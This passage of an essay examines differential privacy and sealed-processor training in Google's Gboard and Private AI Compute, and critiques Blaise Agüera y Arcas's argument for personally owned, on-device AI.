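If $\varepsilon$ is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and nobody who studies the model can tell with confidence whether that person took part. The small number $\delta$, which Google sets to one in ten billion, allows for rare exceptions. The guarantee covers all of a person's text, not just one sentence, but Google counts each device as a separate person, so someone with two phones gets less protection. The guarantee doesn't hide phrases that many people type, since the model would learn those without any one person's data.

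Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Gboard meets this condition. The first step is clipping, which puts a cap $C$ on the length of each phone's update $\Delta$:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

If the cap on an update's length is 5, an update of (6, 8), which has length 10, shrinks to (3, 4). One person's typing, however unusual, can't move the total by more than 5 in one round.

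Second, the server adds random noise in proportion to the cap. Gboard's usual noise multiplier is 7, so with a cap of 5 the noise has a standard deviation of 35 for each parameter. That is enough to hide one phone's contribution but not what thousands of phones have in common. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. After averaging, the noise was about the same in both, and so was the accuracy of the models. But before averaging, the larger rounds had 13 times as much noise to hide each person's contribution.

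The guarantee also weakens each time the same phone takes part. Older methods dealt with this by assuming that the server picks phones at random, which it can't do when phones are available only while charging. Gboard uses the DP-FTRL algorithm, which doesn't need that assumption. It adds noise to the running total of updates from all rounds, and a timer on each phone makes it wait one to six days before taking part again.

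Google began clipping updates and adding noise for its Spanish model in 2020, but without a formal privacy guarantee strong enough to announce. The first such guarantee came in February 2022, for next-word prediction in Spain, with $\varepsilon = 8.9$ (lower values are stronger). By May 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had guarantees, and Google required them for future language models. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 models. The model for Spain had improved to 3.42, while the Brazilian Portuguese model and a Spanish model for Latin America had the lowest value, 0.994. More than 12,000 phones took part in each training round for the Brazilian model, and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

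Differential privacy reduced quality only slightly. In live tests, people chose the US English model's suggestions 0.4% less often than those of its predecessor, which did not use differential privacy, and the German model did 8% better than the n-gram model it replaced.

The privacy guarantee weakens exponentially as $\varepsilon$ grows. Leaving $\delta$ aside, at 0.994 a person's data can make any given outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. At 8.9 the factor is about 7,300, which is very weak protection on its own. Xu and Zhang call values around 10 "reasonable" and cite audits suggesting that such models leak less in practice than the worst case allows. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that most of these models protect privacy is partly empirical, whereas the Brazilian model's mathematical guarantee gives real protection by itself. Languages with few users tend to get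 weaker guarantees because fewer phones can take part in training.

### Sealed processors

Until recently, outsiders had to trust Google's account of what its servers did, including whether they added the noise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that lets outsiders check. It relies on trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running and hide the data from the machine's operator. Google had already used these environments to produce statistics about how people use its products (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*).

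The new system changes what leaves the phone. Phones now upload the training data itself, in encrypted form, and the training happens on Google's servers:

1. Google publishes a policy in a public log. The policy contains the exact training program that may use the data.
2. The phone checks that the policy and the software that manages the keys are both in the log. It then encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
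3. The key manager, which itself runs in sealed processors, releases the decryption keys only to a sealed processor running a program that the policy allows.
4. That program trains the model with clipping and noise, and only the protected results come out. The keys expire after a set time.

Google's engineers never see the data, and anyone can read the program to confirm that it adds the noise.

Training also improves because it no longer has to wait for phones. Under the old system, a Japanese model trained for 38 days on data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Most of the rest were never given any work. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It can also space out each phone's contributions evenly, so it needs less noise. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier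 of 9.54 to match the privacy guarantee that the new one reached with 5.16.

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model from the new system matched the existing English model on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. The new model trained in three weeks instead of two months, and its privacy loss was a third as large when measured by $\rho$, another scale Google uses for differential privacy.

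Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed processors, the design's weak point, have known security flaws. An attacker who broke into one could reach the raw text, whereas an attacker on the earlier system's server would have found only updates. The public logs protect people only if someone competent reads them. The design does remove the phone's limits on model size, although the largest model so far has only 10 million parameters. The researchers also plan to use the system to generate synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that imitate real ones.

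This is no longer federated learning by the 2017 definition, since the training data leave the phone. In 2024 Google adopted a broader definition, which requires that people's devices keep control of their data and of which programs may use them, wherever the computing happens. The new system fits that definition and can protect privacy better than before, but the keyboard is no longer an example of a shared model learning from personal data without collecting them.

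## His case for keeping AI on people's own devices

Agüera y Arcas wanted AI on phones not only for speed, cost and offline use, but also because he thought people should own the AI that becomes part of their lives. He has made this argument about ownership mostly in talks and interviews, a few sentences at a time.

### The argument in his own words

He made this case most clearly at a late-night public debate in Paris in January 2016, three weeks before the federated averaging paper appeared online. He expected technology to become closely integrated with people's bodies, and he didn't want everyone to end up as part of "a single giant super computer". He thought personal technology should extend its owner instead, and said that engineers needed a separate set of tools to build it, ones that work without a connection to a data center.

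He saw a use for central systems. A web address takes everyone who types it to the same place, which requires some central organization, and he admired what Google Docs could do by keeping shared documents on a server. He wanted a balance that lets people act together and also be alone. When the moderator objected that companies and governments controlled nearly all of this technology, he replied that an Android phone belongs to whoever buys it, and that any program running locally on it is "your software running on your data". He called thinking otherwise "learned helplessness".

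In Johannesburg in 2017, he predicted that people would have small AI companions and said they should be "our own and not the extension of Google" or of any other company. TechSmart reported this alongside comments from a Google spokesperson, who stressed the importance of Google Assistant.

In 2022 he told Carnegie Council that he had joined Google and started his group largely "to solve for privacy and individual agency". Deep learning then depended on huge pools of data, which favored the few companies with the biggest web services. He described a model on the phone as "kind of like a prosthetic, rather than a service". He was explaining his motives in hindsight, but the Paris remarks show that he held this view before federated learning was public.

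But privacy, which concerns who learns about a person, is different from agency, which concerns who decides what the technology does. *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing who may have one's data from controlling how they process it, and treats control as the stricter condition. Most objections to his argument arise where it establishes privacy but assumes agency.

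### One face recognizer, two uses

His best example in Paris was face recognition. The software turns a picture of a face into a short list of numbers that stays nearly the same when the light or angle changes, much as Now Playing does for songs. The software could remind a forgetful person of people's names if it ran in an eye implant, or track everyone in London if it were connected to the city's street cameras. He argued that since the software is the same in both cases, what matters is where it runs, who owns it and where its output goes.

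Where an AI model runs matters less than he suggested, because running it locally protects people only if the device is theirs. Suppose every street camera recognized faces on its own chip, deleted the video and sent the police only names and times. No pictures would leave the camera, but this would still be the surveillance he objected to.

He also thought the implant had "very few downsides", but that leaves out the people its wearer looks at. An implant that recognizes only people the wearer has met is a memory aid and hard to object to. With a database of strangers, though, the wearer can name anyone in a crowd, and millions of wearers could together do much of what the street cameras do.

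Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer who shared the stage with him and later became Taiwan's digital minister, offered a better test. Drawing on the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, Tang said that using software is a freedom when it mainly affects the user, and power when it affects many other people. By this test, owning the device is enough to justify using a song recognizer but not a face recognizer.

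### Who decides what the phone learns

In federated learning, a company's server still coordinates the training, and the company chooses the model and its purpose. Gboard's first trial used people's phones to learn when to offer them a search. The records stayed on the phones, but the phones' owners didn't choose what the model was for, and Google had an obvious interest in that purpose.

In Tech Wire Asia's *Google Distinguished Scientist explains what federated learning is*, Agüera y Arcas says his team is challenging "the assumption that products need more data to be helpful". Yet he told Carnegie Council that a major benefit of federated learning is that the volume of data available for learning "suddenly grows a lot". These statements are consistent only if "need" means "need to collect", since federated learning reduces the data a company holds while increasing the data it can learn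 from. That is better news for people worried about leaks than for people worried about Google's influence, because Google can now learn from typing that it could never have collected.

A reasonable reply is that whoever has the phone also has the model and can examine it. Suliman and Leith extracted Gboard's network from the app and worked out what its updates revealed. Outsiders can't do this with a model that stays on a server. An owner can also disconnect the phone and keep using whatever runs locally.

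But owning a phone doesn't give the owner the same control over its software, which the maker can change after the sale. Now Playing once kept everything on the phone but may now send fingerprints to Google's servers. It can also be hard to find out what the software does. The digital rights group EFF agrees that notification summaries should be generated on the phone, but complains that poor documentation leaves companies' privacy practices unclear.

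A project that Google DeepMind and Singapore's government technology agency announced in October 2026 illustrates the difference between keeping data on a device and giving its owner control. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes small models that look for scams in private chats without sending any data to the cloud. This protects privacy well, but whether it also gives people control depends on who can turn the models off and who receives the warnings. If the owner decides and only the owner is warned, the models are the kind of helper Agüera y Arcas had in mind. A law that made them compulsory and had them report to the police would take that control away, even though they still ran on the owner's phone.

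This is plausible. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, a cryptography blog post from January 2025, notes that scam protection and similar assistants put AI "right in the middle of your private messages". The post also mentions the European debate over laws that would require machine learning systems to scan nearly every private message.

### Ties to a platform

On-device features often come with a particular phone, while a website works on almost any phone. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that Google built its July 2026 version of Gemma 4 E2B specifically for the Pixel's Tensor chip. An app that relies on that version won't run the same way on another maker's phone.

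Personal data can tie people to a phone brand more strongly, because an assistant that has spent years learning someone's habits is hard to leave behind. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a sealed area on the phone for the information an assistant needs, which may include a map of the links among the owner's emails, messages and appointments. Google designed this area to stay sealed even if an attacker takes over the rest of the operating system, but an owner who wants to switch to another brand needs a way to take the data along.

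Cloud services also tie people to one company, which holds their data as well, and this weakens the objection to on-device AI. Gemma is a family of open models, so developers can run other versions on other hardware. As a further remedy, Tang suggested in Paris that people should be able to download everything and move it elsewhere. Tang's example was Sandstorm, software for running shared documents on a server that the users trust. Such a server can be useful without belonging to a large company, which makes it a third option besides the phone and a large company's cloud.

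### The doctors' conference

Agüera y Arcas explained federated learning by comparing phones to doctors who treat patients during the year, then meet at an annual conference to share what they have learned without discussing individual cases. The lessons they share correspond to the phones' updates. If the doctors have enough patients, he told Carnegie Council, it is "impossible" to trace a lesson to any one patient.

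The comparison explains the training well but overstates the privacy, because averaging over many people doesn't by itself hide any one of them. Suppose a clinic announces that the average blood pressure of its 99 patients is 120, then announces an average of 120.5 after one more patient joins. The two totals are 11,880 and 12,050, so the new patient's blood pressure is 170. The lesson alone can also identify someone. If a doctor reports how a drug affects a very rare disease, and only one person in town has it, the neighbors will know who the patient was.

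Preventing this requires differential privacy. In the interview, Agüera y Arcas mentioned only secure aggregation, which hides each doctor's report but doesn't limit what the combined lesson reveals.

His claim of "impossible" also went beyond what Google was doing when he made it in January 2022. Google had not yet announced a privacy guarantee for any Gboard model or trained a Gboard language model with secure aggregation. The claim is closer to the truth today, at least for the models with the strongest guarantees.

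### Data that nobody should pool

Agüera y Arcas uses the phrase "dark matter of big data" for data that people type or their sensors record, but that no central body should ever hold. He argues that learning from this data would help people whom central datasets miss. His example is Africa, where Android phones are common but relatively few people use Google Photos and some of the other services that supply training data.

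This is plausible, but he gave no figures showing that federated learning had improved anything for these users. Many of them may also be unable to take part, since Gboard's early requirements for memory and free wireless ruled out the cheapest phones and anyone who relied on mobile data.

Taking part in federated training doesn't guarantee people a model that fits them, because federated averaging is designed to minimize the average loss over everyone's examples. For example, if the model is a single number, the best value might be 0 for the majority and 10 for a minority that supplies 2% of the examples. If each group's loss is the squared distance from its best value, the average loss is lowest at 0.2. This is slightly better for the minority than the 0 it would get if it were left out, but the model still fits it badly.

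Differential privacy makes this harder, since the noise it adds to hide one person's data can also hide a pattern that only a dozen people share. Separate models for different languages and countries help, but the smallest groups benefit least because they have the fewest phones to train on.

His other example was medicine. Laws such as HIPAA in the United States limit the sharing of patient data, but federated learning could find patterns in those data without pooling them. He called health one of the biggest applications of federated learning and said that the first federated learning company worth a billion dollars was in that field, though a high valuation doesn't show that patients get better treatment.

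His argument about ownership also fits medicine poorly. The client in a medical project is usually a hospital, and the patient has no more say over the records than before. The case for letting hospitals learn from one another's patients is good, but it has little to do with devices people own.

### Private AI Compute

The strongest models run in data centers. Apple also promotes on-device AI, but it uses the cloud for harder requests. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest model derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters. A phone can hold a model with perhaps a few billion.

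Agüera y Arcas told Carnegie Council that cloud and device are "compatible with each other" and that the future would include both. Nuñez (2026), in *Your files stay put*, describes a recent product that combines them, an AI agent from Perplexity that uses frontier models in the cloud but passes the confidential parts of a job to a smaller open-weight model on the user's own Mac.

Google's answer is Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini on sealed hardware in its data centers. Google's *Private AI Compute*, the launch announcement from November 2025, promises that personal data are accessible to nobody but the user, "not even Google". At first the system forgot everything when a task ended. In September 2026 Google announced a lasting memory for it, which Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents as "on-device privacy" at the scale of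 the cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, explains how a request will work:

1. The user's device checks that the server is running authentic, unaltered software. Google publishes a tamper-proof record of that software.
2. The device opens an encrypted channel to a sealed part of the server.
3. The server temporarily decrypts the user's stored memory in isolation. Only the user's devices hold the keys that unlock it.
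4. Gemini processes the request, and the server saves anything new and encrypts the memory again.

Someone could then look at assembly instructions through smart glasses and later bring them up on a laptop. Google gives this as an example of what the design allows, not as a finished product.

The protection is serious but not perfect. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the security firm NCC Group found a weakness in the relays that hide where requests come from. Under certain conditions, an attacker could identify users by studying the timing of traffic. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise.

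Lasting memory also gives attackers more data to target. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists "stateless computation" among the core requirements for Apple's equivalent system, which means the servers keep no personal data after answering a request. Google is giving up that safeguard to make its assistant more useful, and is relying on encryption instead.

Private AI Compute comes close to the privacy he wanted. In 2022 he said that encrypted cloud storage could be as private as a person's own device while protecting files from loss, and he called it an important part of the future. But Private AI Compute doesn't meet his other aim, a tool that doesn't depend on its maker. A prosthetic keeps working if its maker goes out of business, and so would the original Now Playing, at least for songs already on the phone. Private AI Compute is a service, so it stops working if the connection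 fails or Google withdraws it, and Google decides which model it uses.

An open model on a person's own phone or computer comes closer to the companion he described in 2017. The owner can run it offline, keep an old version and, with some skill, change it, but it is much weaker than the models that run in data centers. He wanted technology to extend people's abilities without making them depend on a data center, but for the hardest tasks they still have to choose between capability and independence.

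### Recent writing and views on AI risk

His recent work returns to decentralization, this time as a way to build intelligence. *AI Is Evolving* (2025), which he wrote with Manyika, contrasts today's "single giant 'foundation model'", whose parameters stay fixed after training, with systems more like growing social networks. In these, many models would specialize, keep learning and work with people over long periods. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that the most fruitful questions concern "multiplicity" rather than individual models. This argument leaves ownership open, since the cooperating models could all run in one company's data center.

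He told Carnegie Council in 2022 that AI was not among the top existential threats and that climate change was probably the greatest. He also argued that nuclear-style controls, such as limits on materials or knowledge, don't fit a technology that anyone can build and use. He based the first view on how he thought AI systems worked and the second on how openly companies published their research, so neither depends on federated learning.

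The second view looks weaker now that the strongest models are not open to everyone. According to the same Bloomberg report, Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year for its version of Gemini. Agüera y Arcas also said he worried most about advanced technology putting more capabilities into more people's hands, which is in tension with his wish to give everyone an AI of their own.
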